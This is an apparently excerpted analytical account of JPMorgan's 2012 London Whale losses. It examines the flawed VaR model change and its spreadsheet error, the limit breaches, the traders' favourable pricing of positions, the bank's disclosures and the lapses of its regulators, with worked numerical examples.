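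The group also did not compare the new model's results with the old one's. As the Task Force reconstructed its reasoning, the group saw no purpose in a comparison because the new model was more sophisticated and should be expected to be more accurate. But the review was supposed to test whether it was more accurate. A comparison could not have settled which model was right, but a gap of about half would have needed an explanation, and looking for one might have led the reviewers to examine the spreadsheets. The bank already had both sets of figures, because staff had used them for the 44% forecast sent to senior managers ten days before the approval.

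Late in the review, the group discovered that it had never examined one part of the model. A VaR model has to price each position to calculate how much the portfolio would gain or lose on a given day. The reviewers believed that the CIO was pricing positions with an approved program from an outside vendor, but the CIO was using a set of tools called West End, which the same analyst had written. The reviewers ran a limited comparison of the two and let the approval go ahead.

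The Model Review Group also knew how the figures were produced each day. According to the Task Force's account, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, someone had to copy and paste data through a series of Excel spreadsheets. The group called the process "error prone" but approved the model, with an action plan that required the CIO to automate the calculation. The CIO never did, and the group had no good reason to expect that it would.

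The traders had meanwhile been pressing for a decision. On 23 January, the day Dimon approved the higher limit, the trader who supervised the analyst wrote that the analyst should "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation" and in the bank's quantitative research group. The Task Force found some evidence that this pressure sped up the review and may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the operational flaws. The reviewers also had reason to hurry because the temporary limit was due to expire on 31 January. If they had taken another month, the bank would have had to extend the exception or make the CIO sell.

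The Model Review Group found several of the model's faults but approved it on the CIO's promise to fix them. It could have withheld approval until the CIO had done so.

### The spreadsheet error

The best-known fault, which was discovered only after the losses had begun, was in a formula that measured daily changes in certain market rates. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treated it as an extreme case of a very common problem, since people who share a spreadsheet at work can introduce mistakes when entering data or editing formulas.

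One of the rates was the hazard rate, the yearly probability of default implied by the price of credit protection. It is roughly the credit spread, which is the yearly cost of protection, divided by the share of the debt that lenders would lose in a default. If the spread is 0.96% and lenders would lose 60%, the hazard rate is 1.6%. If the spread then widens to 1.056%, the hazard rate rises to 1.76%.

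To use this move in a VaR calculation, the model has to express it as a proportion, so that it can apply the same proportional change to today's rates. The analyst meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates:

(1.76 − 1.60) ÷ 1.68 = 9.5%

Dividing the change in the hazard rate by the average of the old and new rates has an advantage over the more familiar method of dividing by the old rate, because a rise and the fall that reverses it come out as the same percentage. If the rate goes from 1.60% to 1.76% and back, dividing by the old rate gives a rise of 10% and a fall of 9.1%, while dividing by the average gives 9.5% for both.

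The spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead:

(1.76 − 1.60) ÷ 3.36 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halves every calculated change. The next table applies the two formulas to three days, for an imaginary position that loses $5 million for each 1% rise in the hazard rate.

| Hazard rate | Change, using the average | Change, using the sum | Loss, using the average | Loss, using the sum |
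|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00% to 2.10% | 4.9% | 2.4% | $24.4m | $12.2m |
| 1.60% to 1.76% | 9.5% | 4.8% | $47.6m | $23.8m |
| 1.50% to 1.80% | 18.2% | 9.1% | $90.9m | $45.5m |

If every simulated loss is half as large as it should be, the ranking of the days stays the same, so the average of the 33 worst losses, which JPMorgan used as its VaR, is also half as large as it should be.

The CIO's VaR fell by half on 30 January, from $132 million to $66 million, but the formula error may not explain the whole drop. The Task Force concluded that the error probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not tell by how much it lowered the VaR. It did not know whether the error affected every instrument, and the same formula also measured changes in correlations, which would have offset part of the effect. It also could not establish when the error entered the spreadsheet,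 so the formula may still have been correct on 30 January. The CIO's VaR also covered holdings other than credit derivatives, to which the new model did not apply, and the new method was expected to give a lower figure even without the error.

A second fault in the data also tended to lower the model's estimate of risk. Some tranches traded so rarely that the spreadsheets contained the same price for several days in a row, so the model registered no change on those days. Suppose a price moves every day but the recorded price is updated only every fifth day. Four days in five then show no gain or loss, and the fifth shows a week's movement at once. If the true daily moves are independent and follow a bell curve, the average loss on the worst eighth of days comes out about 13% too low. The bias can be larger in a portfolio of many tranches whose prices are updated on different days, because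 losses that happened together then appear on separate days and are partly offset by gains elsewhere. The CIO tried to fill the gaps by estimating moves in rarely traded tranches from more active ones, but the Task Force found that it did so inconsistently.

The law professor James Kwak, whose comments Business Insider reported, pointed out that when an error in a VaR model makes a portfolio look too risky, the bank acts on the result, so traders have every reason to look for the error. An error that makes the portfolio look safer can go unnoticed. A bank could therefore end up with a model that understates risk even if its staff made honest mistakes equally often in both directions. In January, the CIO had an unusually strong incentive to find errors that overstated risk, because its alternative to a lower VaR was to sell.

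### The case against the old model

The traders had an argument for replacing the old model, which was said to have gone a whole year without an exception. A 95% VaR should produce about twelve a year, so the model's defenders within the bank had little evidence that it was accurate.

On a given day, an accurate 95% model has a 95% chance of producing no exception. If the days are independent, the chance of no exceptions in 250 trading days is 0.95 to the 250th power, or about 1 in 371,000. At face value, this means the old model's VaR was almost certainly too high.

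Trading days are not fully independent, because large losses tend to cluster in turbulent periods. Fewer, longer clusters make a year with no exceptions more likely. A crude way to estimate this effect is to divide days into blocks and assume that either every day in a block is an exception or none is.

| Length of block | Independent blocks in 250 days | Chance of a year with no exceptions |
|---|---|---|
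| 1 day | 250 | 1 in 371,000 |
| 5 days | 50 | 7.7% |
| 10 days | 25 | 27.7% |

Real losses are much less regular than this, so the true probability for an accurate model is probably well below the figures in the lower rows. The assumption still makes a very large difference. A one-year sample can also produce a clean record after markets calm down, because the turbulent days stay in the sample for a year and keep the VaR high.

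The dispute was over the old model's treatment of credit derivatives, so the relevant count of exceptions is the one for the Synthetic Credit Portfolio alone. A year without exceptions for the CIO as a whole would be much weaker evidence, because the office also held about $350 billion of securities, and gains on those could hide days when the credit derivatives lost more than their own VaR. Even in the credit portfolio, the daily result depended partly on the prices that traders assigned to tranches that seldom changed hands. If a price stayed the same from one day to the next, the position recorded no loss and could not contribute to an exception.

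If the count was for the right portfolio, though, and the days were close to independent, it would justify a lower VaR but not establish how much lower. For a model to have even a 5% chance of a year without exceptions, losses must exceed its VaR on no more than about 1.2% of days. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve, such a VaR is at least 37% higher than the correct 95% VaR. If the same correction applied to the CIO's entire VaR of $132 million, the true figure would have been $96 million or less. At $96 million, the CIO would still have been just over its limit.

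A year without exceptions would also be consistent with a much larger error. If the old VaR was double the correct figure, as the new model implied, an exception would occur only about once in eight years. The record therefore couldn't show whether the old VaR needed a cut of 27% or 50%. A full backtest of the new model could have shown this, but the reviewers did not ask for one. Over a year, the backtest should have shown about thirteen exceptions if the new model's figure of $66 million was right, and about fifty-four if the old model was right.

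In May 2012 JPMorgan withdrew the new model and went back to the old one, which put the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter at $129 million instead of the $67 million the bank had announced.

### The limit that stayed at $95 million

On 30 January, under the new model, the CIO went from $37 million over its limit to $29 million under it, although the amount the bank could lose had not changed over the weekend. Even if the model had been accurate, the bank would have had to decide whether to change the limit.

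One could argue for leaving the limit unchanged. If a VaR limit of $95 million means that the bank accepts losing more than $95 million on one day in twenty, and a better model puts the figure for the current positions at $66 million, then the traders may use the difference. On this argument, the old model's error had been costing the bank money by making it hold smaller positions than it wanted.

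The weakness of this defence is that the managers had chosen $95 million while looking at the old model's figures. In practice, they had agreed to a portfolio of the size that had a value-at-risk of $95 million under the old model. Under the new model, a portfolio of the same composition could be twice as large. Perhaps the managers would have accepted such a portfolio if asked directly, but nobody was asked whether the CIO should be allowed to double its positions. On 23 January the managers raised the bank's limit by 12% for eight days, and the decision on 30 January was made by a group of model reviewers, whose job was to judge a calculation.

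Lowering the limit in proportion, to $47.5 million, would have kept that question separate from the choice of model. With a VaR of $66 million, the CIO would still have exceeded the limit and would have had to sell positions or justify an exception. A manager who believed in the new model could then have argued for a higher limit and explained what the extra positions were for.

There was a proposal to cut the CIO's limit to $70 million. The next table compares the three possible limits. The third column of figures gives each limit's equivalent under the old model, assuming the new model halves the VaR of any portfolio the CIO might hold.

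| CIO limit under the new model | Position of the CIO at a VaR of $66m | Same limit in the old model's terms |
|---|---|---|
| $95m (kept) | $29m of room | $190m |
| $70m (proposed) | $4m of room | $140m |
| $47.5m (in proportion) | $18.5m over | $95m |

The $70 million limit would still have allowed positions 47% larger than before. It would have ended the breach without requiring the traders to reverse the portfolio's growth up to that point. They would have had $4 million of room, enough to expand a portfolio of the same mix by only about 6% before reaching the limit again.

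Under the old model, at the risk officer's estimate of $1 million of VaR for each $1 billion of index, the CIO would have had to shed $37 billion on 27 January to get back to the $95 million limit. With that estimate halved under the new model, the traders could buy another $58 billion under the same limit, or $8 billion under a proposed limit of $70 million, which the bank did not adopt. These figures are rough, because a purchase that offsets an existing position adds less to VaR, or even reduces it.

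## February to May 2012: the position triples and the other warnings are dismissed

The Synthetic Credit Portfolio's net notional grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year, according to a JPMorgan summary that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published with its hearing record. By 30 March 2012 it had reached $157 billion. The traders had stopped trading a week earlier, so they had added $106 billion in under twelve weeks, an average of nearly $1.9 billion per working day.

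### Why the portfolio grew

The growth in early 2012 began as an attempt to reduce the portfolio's capital requirement. In December 2011 the bank's senior managers had told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The traders had estimated that closing positions, the obvious way to do this, would be expensive. In January Ina Drew, the head of the CIO, asked to review the plan for unwinding the portfolio to "maximize p l" (profit and loss), and added that there might be "a tad more room" on risk-weighted assets. The traders already held short positions in high-yield indices, which gained when weaker companies got into trouble. They kept many of these and sold protection on investment-grade indices to offset them. The premiums from the new contracts would help pay for the old ones.

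This kind of offset requires a large notional position. Suppose protection costs 6% a year on the high-yield index and 1% on the investment-grade index, and both contracts expire at the same time. If all spreads widen by a tenth, the cost rises by 0.6 percentage points on the high-yield index and 0.1 on the investment-grade index. A trader therefore needs about $6 billion of the investment-grade index to offset $1 billion of the high-yield index.

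In early 2012, the long positions did not offset the losses on the short positions. Credit markets were rallying, so the short positions lost money. The long positions should have gained, but many were in series 9 of the investment-grade index, an old series whose price did not keep up with the rally. Bruno Iksil, the trader whom rivals called the London Whale, told his supervisor in a recorded call in March that the rally was "lagging so much that actually we have to show loss".

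Iksil had seen the danger by the end of January. He wrote that the notionals were becoming "scary", that the upside was limited, and that the only course he could see was to "let the book simply die". He also described how efforts to control the portfolio's losses were making it bigger, which increased its losses when prices moved the wrong way. Buying also appealed to a trader with a large position in a small market because each new purchase supported the price of what he already held, though only as long as he kept buying.

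By April the CIO's net position in series 9 of the North American investment-grade index was $82.2 billion. A JPMorgan employee calculated that this equaled 10 to 15 days of the whole market's trading volume. Selling it at no more than a fifth of each day's volume would have taken 50 to 75 trading days. The CIO held another $35 billion in the equivalent European series, or 8 to 12 days of volume.

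If the contracts had about five years left to run, each hundredth of a percentage point on the spread was worth roughly $41 million on the North American position alone. Selling at just a tenth of a percentage point worse than the market spread would have cost $411 million.

### What the old model would have reported

The CIO's official VaR showed almost none of this. On 6 April it was $68 million under the new model, below the $95 million limit. Under the old model it would have been $192 million, double the CIO's limit and well above the $125 million limit that had applied to the whole bank in early January.

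| | New model | Old model | Old figure divided by new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January | $66m | $132m | 2.0 |
| 6 April | $68m | $192m | 2.8 |
| First-quarter average | $67m | $129m | 1.9 |

Between late January and 6 April, the old model's figure rose by 45% and the new model's by 3%. If the new model had only halved every result, its figure would also have risen by 45%, to $96 million (half the old model's $192 million), and the CIO would have been back over its limit by early April. The new model must also have assigned less risk to the added positions than the old one did, perhaps because it assumed that they offset more of the risk in the existing ones, or because stale tranche prices hid losses that occurred together. The published figures do not separate these effects.

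The old model would have kept the CIO in breach through most of the quarter, but managers could not have used it to see how much they could lose. If daily results are independent, a one-day VaR of $192 million corresponds to about $1.5 billion over the roughly 60 trading days the CIO needed to get out, which is a quarter of the eventual loss.

### The Comprehensive Risk Measure

Another model, the Comprehensive Risk Measure (CRM), did produce figures in the billions. The CRM is the one-year severe-case loss in the Basel 2.5 rules, and JPMorgan's central quantitative research staff were already calculating it for the CIO's portfolio.

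| Date of positions | CRM | Change from previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | $1.97bn | |
| 18 January | $3.15bn | up 60% |
| 22 February | $6.3bn | up 100% |

The CIO received no results for the five weeks between the last two dates, when the new VaR model replaced the old one. It was also already disputing the central staff's figures. In January the CIO calculated the portfolio's RWA at $20.9 billion, while quantitative research had calculated an average of $40.3 billion for December. At a capital ratio of 8%, the difference amounted to about $1.6 billion of capital.

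Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, saw the $6.3 billion figure at the beginning of March and wrote that the new CRM numbers looked like "garbage" because they were two to three times the earlier ones. This was a fair reason to check the calculation, since the model was new and a severe-case figure that doubles between two readings may well contain a mistake. But the increase could equally have meant that the portfolio had grown, which the CIO could have checked in its own records.

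The bank's head of model risk, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, looked into the increase of about $3 billion in the result. He told the CIO that its staff had confirmed $33 billion of additional long index positions between the January and February readings, and that these fully explained the increase.

A rough calculation supports his explanation. An extra loss of $3.15 billion is 9.5% of $33 billion of notional. On a contract with five years to run, the spread would have to widen by about 1.9 percentage points to cause a loss of that size. Investment-grade spreads in North America widened by about that much in 2008, so the figure was consistent with what the new positions could lose in a very bad year.

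The CIO responded by looking for ways to reduce the charge, which applied only to tranches and their hedges. On 7 March the analyst who had built the new VaR model proposed minimising the total capital requirement by splitting the portfolio into two books, one under the CRM and one under the rules' other measures. He suggested the bank might be leaving $6.3 billion "on the table". He wrote that he saw this as finding the best result of "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula", not as exploiting the rules.

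A bank that can choose which measure applies to each position can lower its capital requirement without changing its holdings. For example, one position might need $3 billion of capital under the CRM and $2 billion under the other measures, while a second might need $1.5 billion under the CRM and $4 billion under the others. If offsets between the two do not matter, the pair needs $4.5 billion when both are under the CRM and $6 billion when neither is, but only $3.5 billion when the bank assigns each position to whichever measure requires less capital.

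The analyst had some grounds for the proposal, since the rules distinguished two kinds of book, every bank had to decide which positions went in each, and a hedge belongs with the position it hedges. But a decision made on those grounds would have started from the purpose of each position, while the proposal started from the total.

In a March email about priorities, the supervisor of the London traders wrote that the CIO would not be able to defend its positions if it really had to reduce the portfolio. He wrote, "We need to win on the methodology", and then on diversification, meaning the credit the portfolio received for risks that offset each other.

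### Did the CRM predict the loss?

Many accounts treat the February figure of $6.3 billion as a forecast because it is so close to the final loss of $6.2 billion. *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* article, says a risk gauge "projected" that the bank could lose $6.3 billion. *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, from the investor website Insider Monkey, goes further and says the figure "proved correct".

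The CRM estimated a loss that the portfolio should exceed in only one year out of a thousand, or one in a hundred at the lower confidence level that JPMorgan's head of quantitative research gave. At either level, an accurate model in February would have implied that the portfolio was very unlikely to lose $6.3 billion within the year.

When a loss reaches the CRM figure within months, the main explanations are that the year was extraordinarily bad or that the figure was too low. Credit markets in 2012 did not see a repeat of 2008. On a bell curve, if the true one-in-a-thousand loss was double the CRM figure, the chance of losing at least $6.3 billion in a year was about 6%, some sixty times the 0.1% implied by the model. If the final loss can be compared directly with the February portfolio, the CRM was probably too low.

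The two figures are not directly comparable, because the traders went on adding positions for another month. If they added $40 billion after 22 February, and the CRM rose by as much per billion as it had over the previous $33 billion, it would have reached about $10 billion by the end of March. A loss of $6.2 billion is still severe beside that figure, but its close match with the February CRM depends on the week in which the model was run.

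The CRM was useful even to a manager who doubted the $6.3 billion figure. It was in the billions while the official VaR was in the tens of millions, and it rose as the portfolio grew. That was reason enough to ask what the traders had bought since January. They had bought $33 billion of long index positions in five weeks, which was itself a warning.

### The credit-spread, stress and stop-loss limits

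The CIO also went over its other limits. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of CIO limits and advisories between January and April, or about four each trading day.

The longest breach was of the limit on losses if every credit spread widened by a hundredth of a percentage point. The CIO was 100% over this limit in January and more than 270% over it in early February. When staff asked Drew to approve an increase, she agreed, writing "I have no memory of this limit" and adding that it was old and needed to be recast along with others. By 17 April, the CIO had been in breach for 71 days and was 1,074% over the limit, according to an internal notice cited by Insider Monkey.

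The CIO's risk staff had a technical objection to this limit that had some merit. A spread change of a hundredth of a percentage point is much more significant for a safe company than for a risky one. For example, a portfolio might be long $50 billion of an investment-grade index at a spread of 1% and short $10 billion of a high-yield index at 6%, with five years left on both.

| Change in spreads | Long investment grade | Short high yield | Total |
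|---|---|---|---|
| All widen by 0.01 percentage points | –$25m | +$5m | –$20m |
| All widen by a tenth of their level | –$250m | +$300m | +$50m |
| High yield narrows by a tenth, investment grade unchanged | $0 | –$300m | –$300m |

The portfolio loses money when credit worsens under the first measure and gains under the second. The second is closer to how spreads usually behave, and the CIO had a separate limit based on it, but it still assumes that all spreads move together. Neither measure covers the scenario in the third row, which is closer to what was happening in early 2012.

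Replacing a crude limit with a better one would have been reasonable if the better one had restrained the traders. In March, however, the CIO also breached the better limit, which was based on proportional moves, as well as its limit on losses in hypothetical crises and its stop-loss advisory. A flaw in the limit might explain a single breach, but by late March the CIO would have had to explain breaches of four measures, each built differently. The official VaR was the only major measure still within its limit, and the bank had just replaced the model used to calculate it.

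JPMorgan had not limited the share of a single market that the CIO could hold, although its investment bank had such concentration limits. A limit of five days' trading volume in any one index would have allowed the CIO to hold between $27 billion and $41 billion of series 9, and it held two to three times that. Such a limit is crude because it ignores hedges. But it requires only the size of the position and the volume of the market, not correlations, price history or default rates, so a trader has much less to dispute.

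### The prices that hid losses

The stop-loss advisory also had a weakness, because it applied to the losses the CIO reported, and the traders supplied the prices used to calculate those losses.

A dealer in credit derivatives quotes two prices, one for buying and one for selling. The usual practice, which the CIO followed until early 2012, was to value a position near the midpoint. Accounting rules allow another price within the range if it better represents what the position would fetch. From late January the London traders increasingly picked prices at the end of the range that favoured them. If dealers quote spreads of 1.00% and 1.04% on an $82.2 billion position, valuing it at 1.00% instead of the 1.02% midpoint makes it look $82 million better. The choice matters more for tranches because their quotes are much wider.

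Iksil's junior colleague Julien Grout, who entered the prices, kept a spreadsheet for several days in March tracking how far they differed from midpoint prices. On 16 March the portfolio's reported loss for the year was $161 million, but at midpoint prices it would have been $593 million. That day Iksil told Grout in a recorded call, "I can't keep this going", and called the situation "idiotic". In messages the same day the two discussed a gap of $300 million that might reach $1 billion by the end of the month.

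On 20 March the daily report showed a loss of $40 million for the day and $275 million for the year, and the traders commented in it that a further "lag" of $600 million to $800 million was material. This was a sign to the CIO's managers that the headline figure was incomplete, although "lag" could mean either money already lost or a temporary oddity in prices. Three days later Iksil wrote to a colleague that "you don't lose 500M without consequences", when the official loss for the year was about $277 million.

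JPMorgan's valuation control group checked the traders' prices at the end of each month and accepted those that fell within a set distance of independent prices. That kind of check catches a single badly wrong price but can miss a large bias made up of many small ones. Suppose a portfolio has 20 positions, and each passes if its value is within $25 million of the independent value. If honest errors fall anywhere in that range, they mostly cancel, and the typical error on the total is about $65 million. If a trader pushes every price to the favourable edge of the range, every position still passes, but the total is wrong by $500 million. Adding up the signed differences would have exposed the pattern.

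People outside the CIO noticed it in other ways. JPMorgan's investment bank valued some of the same contracts differently, and in March CIO staff considered settling the disagreement for as much as $350 million. Counterparties also objected. The two sides of a derivative normally exchange collateral as its value changes, so each calculates that value, and several banks' figures were much worse for JPMorgan than the CIO's. "This isn't a good sign on our valuation process", one employee wrote in April. The disputes with counterparties peaked at $690 million.

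In May the bank's finance staff reviewed the CIO's prices and concluded that they were acceptable under accounting rules because they fell within the range of dealers' quotes. The staff also estimated that the CIO would have reported a first-quarter loss of about $1.2 billion, instead of $719 million, if it had used midpoints.

### From the trading halt to 10 May

On 23 March Drew ordered the traders to stop trading the portfolio. It stopped growing, but the CIO still held everything it had bought, and its purchases were no longer supporting prices. The reported year-to-date loss rose from $277 million on 22 March to $719 million on 30 March. By the end of the month, a CIO email about a "crisis action plan" described the office as in "crisis mode".

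The positions became public on 6 April, when the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg published articles about a JPMorgan trader whose trades were large enough to distort credit indices. The articles confirmed to rival traders that he held more than he could easily sell.

When senior managers asked how large the losses could get, the London side estimated in an April email that, excluding "very adverse marks", the loss from market moves or any economic scenario would not exceed $200 million. That was about one day's VaR under the old model and about a thirtieth of the CRM figure the CIO had received the month before.

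On 10 April, the first full trading day after the Easter weekend, the CIO estimated the day's loss at $5.7 million. About ninety minutes later, after an argument among the traders, it raised the estimate to $394.7 million. The revised figure was nearly six times the CIO's VaR under the new model and about twice its VaR under the old one. Some of the loss probably occurred on earlier days, when the traders had used favourable prices, so the figure is not a reliable test of either model. It was also more than half the loss reported for the entire first quarter.

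Three days later JPMorgan announced its first-quarter results. Asked about the press coverage, Dimon called it "a complete tempest in a teapot". The chief financial officer, Douglas Braunstein, told analysts that the bank was very comfortable with its positions and that regulators had full information about them. In the accompanying figures, the bank reported the CIO's average VaR for the quarter as $67 million, but did not mention that it had changed the model in January or that the old model would have produced a figure nearly twice as high.

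This omission mattered more than an ordinary change of method would have, because analysts were trying to find out whether the CIO had taken on unusual risk, and VaR was the only risk figure for the unit that the bank published every quarter. Investors who compared the $67 million with earlier quarters' figures were unknowingly comparing results from two different models. The executives could reasonably have believed in April that the new model was better, since the bank's reviewers had approved it, but that belief would not have justified publishing the new figure without an explanation.

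On 10 May the bank filed its full quarterly report, which revised the average VaR to $129 million. Dimon told analysts that the bank had judged the new model inadequate and gone back to the old one. He also disclosed that the portfolio had lost more than $2 billion since the end of March and described the strategy as "flawed, complex, poorly reviewed, poorly executed, and poorly monitored".

### The size of the loss

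The first-quarter loss has several published values, and most of the differences come from the prices behind them.

| Basis | First-quarter loss |
|---|---|
| The traders' prices, as first reported | $719m |
| Midpoint prices, in the bank's May review | about $1.2bn |
| As restated in July | $1,379m |

The first figure, $719 million, is the sum of $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. In July, after listening to recorded calls such as Iksil's, JPMorgan announced that it no longer trusted the traders' prices and reduced its first-quarter revenue by $660 million. Adding this to the first figure gives $1,379 million.

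Senator Levin later put the corrected loss at "more than $1.4 billion", which is at least $21 million too high if the other two figures are right. Rounding is the most likely cause. JPMorgan gave the portfolio's loss as $5.8 billion for the first half of the year and $4.4 billion for the second quarter, which leaves $1.4 billion for the first quarter. Since both figures are rounded to the nearest $100 million, the first-quarter loss could be anything from $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion. That range includes $1,379 million, so the figures don't show that the loss was more than $1.4 billion.

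| Period in 2012 | Loss | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter, restated | $1.4bn | $1.4bn |
| Second quarter | $4.4bn | $5.8bn |
| Second half | at least $0.4bn | at least $6.2bn |

Almost 80% of the loss therefore came after the end of March, when the traders had already stopped adding to the portfolio.

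## 2012 to 2017: the investigations, and whether the model change caused the losses

The JPMorgan Task Force published its account of the losses in January 2013, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own in March. The two accounts agree on most events but differ on motives. The Task Force described poor judgement, weak controls and honest mistakes. The Senate investigators concluded that CIO staff had manipulated models to lower reported risk.

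### Error or manipulation

The Task Force consisted of the bank's own managers, overseen by a committee of independent directors, and could search millions of pages and tens of thousands of recordings. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations collected nearly 90,000 documents and held more than 50 interviews and briefings. Four former employees directly involved in the trading refused to cooperate, and the Subcommittee could not compel them to because they lived abroad. It had to infer the traders' intentions mostly from emails, recordings and other people's testimony.

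Michael Cavanagh, who led the Task Force, blamed the traders, the managers who had not examined their strategy, the risk managers who had not restrained them, and the senior executives who had supervised the CIO less strictly than other divisions. The Task Force accepted that CIO staff had thought the old VaR model too conservative and had expected the new one to be more accurate.

The case for manipulation rests on evidence that the CIO wanted its models to show less risk. Levin set out this evidence in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules* (2012), a letter he sent to bank regulators in May 2013 and misdated by a year. In the early summer of 2011 Javier Martin-Artajo, the head of the London credit traders, asked the analyst for new VaR models that would produce lower figures. In December Martin-Artajo sent Drew a plan to cut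 the portfolio's risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. Selling positions would account for $2 billion of the cut and "model reductions" for $7 billion. Late in January, days before the new VaR model was approved, someone at the CIO predicted in an email that "limit issues should therefore cease beginning from Monday".

These documents show that CIO staff wanted lower figures before anyone had established that lower figures were correct, but not that anyone falsified a calculation. Neither investigation produced evidence that the analyst made the spreadsheet error on purpose. The December plan is also weaker evidence about the January model than it first appears, because it concerned models used for capital and VaR accounted for only $0.5 billion of the $7 billion. Most of the rest was to come from the CRM.

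The emails show that the request for a lower figure came from the people whose positions the model limited. They do not establish motive, because a trader who sincerely believes that a model overstates risk will also ask for a lower figure.

### The bank's defence

Cavanagh told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations on 15 March 2013 that a bank could properly plan to reduce its risk-weighted assets by changing models if independent staff approved the changes and managers knew where the reduction came from. Levin asked whether the December 2011 plan mentioned accuracy, and Cavanagh said it did not. His principle is reasonable, since the Basel 2.5 models were new and some corrections would lower their results. But it depends on the quality of the independent review, which was poor in January 2012.

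Drew testified that she had relied heavily on the new VaR model and that independent reviewers had worked on it for seven months. About seven months passed between Martin-Artajo's first request and the approval, so she was probably including the time the analyst spent building the model. The analyst said that, after a request in October, he had spent two months under pressure producing the version used for risk limits. Drew did not know whether anyone had backtested the model.

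Ashley Bacon, the bank's acting chief risk officer, conceded that a model that halved VaR overnight called for "a lot of inquiry and explanation" and that the backtesting had been insufficient. He denied that the bank had ignored the January breach. He said senior managers had heard about it and had accepted an explanation about the new model that turned out to be wrong.

The bank's account was weakest on how the traders priced their positions. Cavanagh at first called it a coincidence that they had moved away from midpoint prices as losses grew. Under further questioning he agreed that they had done it to reduce the reported loss, and that the Task Force's report had not said so. This makes it harder to assume that the traders acted in good faith on the VaR model, though it does not show that they tampered with it.

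Executives had also described the portfolio as a hedge, meaning that it would gain when the bank's other assets lost value in a credit crisis. But before the April earnings call, Braunstein had received estimates that the portfolio would lose $163 million if credit spreads widened by 10% and $918 million if they widened by 50%. He answered that it would still have gained if many companies had defaulted, one of ten scenarios in the analysis, but accepted that, in hindsight, it had not worked as a hedge.

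In a letter to *Financial News* in February 2016, Iksil wrote that the CIO's senior management had initiated, approved and monitored the strategy he carried out. He published a longer account online the following year. His worried emails from January 2012 support part of his account. So does Drew's 2010 remark to an OCC examiner, which she confirmed at the hearing, that top executives including Dimon fully understood the CIO's investment decisions. Drew, however, testified that nobody had told her in time about very large purchases in late March. Both had reason to shift responsibility to others, and their dispute is about who approved the trades, not why the bank changed its model.

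### What the OCC knew

The OCC received copies of the January emails that forecast a 44% fall in the CIO's VaR, but didn't ask about them. Scott Waterhouse, its lead examiner at JPMorgan, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that his staff knew a new model was coming and associated it with Basel 2.5. They planned to review all the Basel 2.5 models in the summer.

That explains why the model was changed, but not why the new one gave a lower figure. Michael Sullivan, an OCC economist who led the agency's internal review, said the old model left out correlation risk, the risk of changes in how closely borrowers' fortunes move together. The OCC had already made JPMorgan's investment bank add this risk to its own model, and had not realised that the CIO's model still lacked it. Sullivan said adding it would not explain the big drop in VaR. The OCC could also have looked into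 the change at once, as it had when the CIO changed its VaR model for mortgage servicing rights (the right to earn fees for collecting other lenders' mortgage payments). On that occasion it sent an examiner and an economist to check the model.

JPMorgan had not submitted the new model to the OCC for approval because it intended to use the model for risk limits and public filings, not for capital. The OCC was therefore not formally required to rule on it. The OCC later concluded that the bank should have sought approval. Waterhouse also said he would have expected the bank to reset its VaR limit when the model changed.

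The bank made supervision harder. On 30 January the CIO's chief financial officer told the OCC that the book containing the credit derivatives was shrinking. Drew later said this described the plan for the whole year. The OCC then received none of the CIO's monthly management reports until April. Braunstein blamed a change of format, after which he said staff had mistakenly sent the reports only to two other regulators. On 16 April Drew told the OCC that the first-quarter loss was $580 million, a figure she said the finance staff had confirmed. The bank's internal figure for the quarter was $719 million, and by 16 April the loss for the year had reached $1.2 billion.

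But the OCC had enough information to ask questions. It did not chase the missing reports until mid-April. The bank also sent it notices of limit breaches, and these multiplied:

| Period | Breaches involving the credit portfolio |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2011 | 6 |
| First quarter of 2012 | 170 |
| April 2012 | 160 |

Waterhouse had 65 examiners at the bank and said they had concentrated on the investment bank, where they thought the risk was greater. Sullivan called the portfolio "obscure but not hidden" and found that it had caused large, sustained breaches in early 2011, a year before the model change. The bank said at the time that it was struggling to keep track of breaches, and the OCC let the matter drop.

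Once the losses were public, the OCC examined how JPMorgan managed its VaR models across the bank. According to Levin's letter, the OCC concluded in November 2012 that this management was weak and an "unsafe and unsound banking practice". JPMorgan was using 40 VaR models that its Model Review Group had rejected. A CIO model used for capital had run for several years without internal approval, because its developers never supplied the documents the reviewers had requested, and the reviewers had not told senior managers. The OCC made the bank recalculate and raise its risk-weighted assets.

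These findings extend the Task Force's criticism of weak controls well beyond the CIO. They also help explain the approval in January, because reviewers who had seen the bank use 40 models against their advice had little reason to think another refusal would stop the traders.

### The Federal Reserve Bank of New York

The Federal Reserve supervised JPMorgan's parent company through the New York Fed, whose staff had noticed risks at the CIO years before the losses. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014) describes three examinations that never took place. The New York Fed planned a review of the CIO's trading in 2008 and an examination of its governance and risk management in 2010. In between, a Federal Reserve team comparing several banks recommended a full examination of the office.

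The inspector general's staff attributed the failures to competing priorities, a shortage of examiners and poor control over planning. The New York Fed then lost much of its staff's knowledge of the CIO in a 2011 reorganisation. The inspector general's staff criticised the New York Fed more sharply for not discussing its concerns with the OCC, as it was expected to do under Federal Reserve guidance. Because the New York Fed was too busy to examine the CIO itself, it had more reason to alert the OCC.

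Responsibility for supervising the trades was also unclear. JPMorgan's national bank, which the OCC supervised, made the trades through its London branch but ultimately booked them in an Edge Act corporation. The Federal Reserve examines these corporations, which are subsidiaries for international business. Staff at the two agencies did not share an understanding of how the Federal Reserve carried out those examinations.

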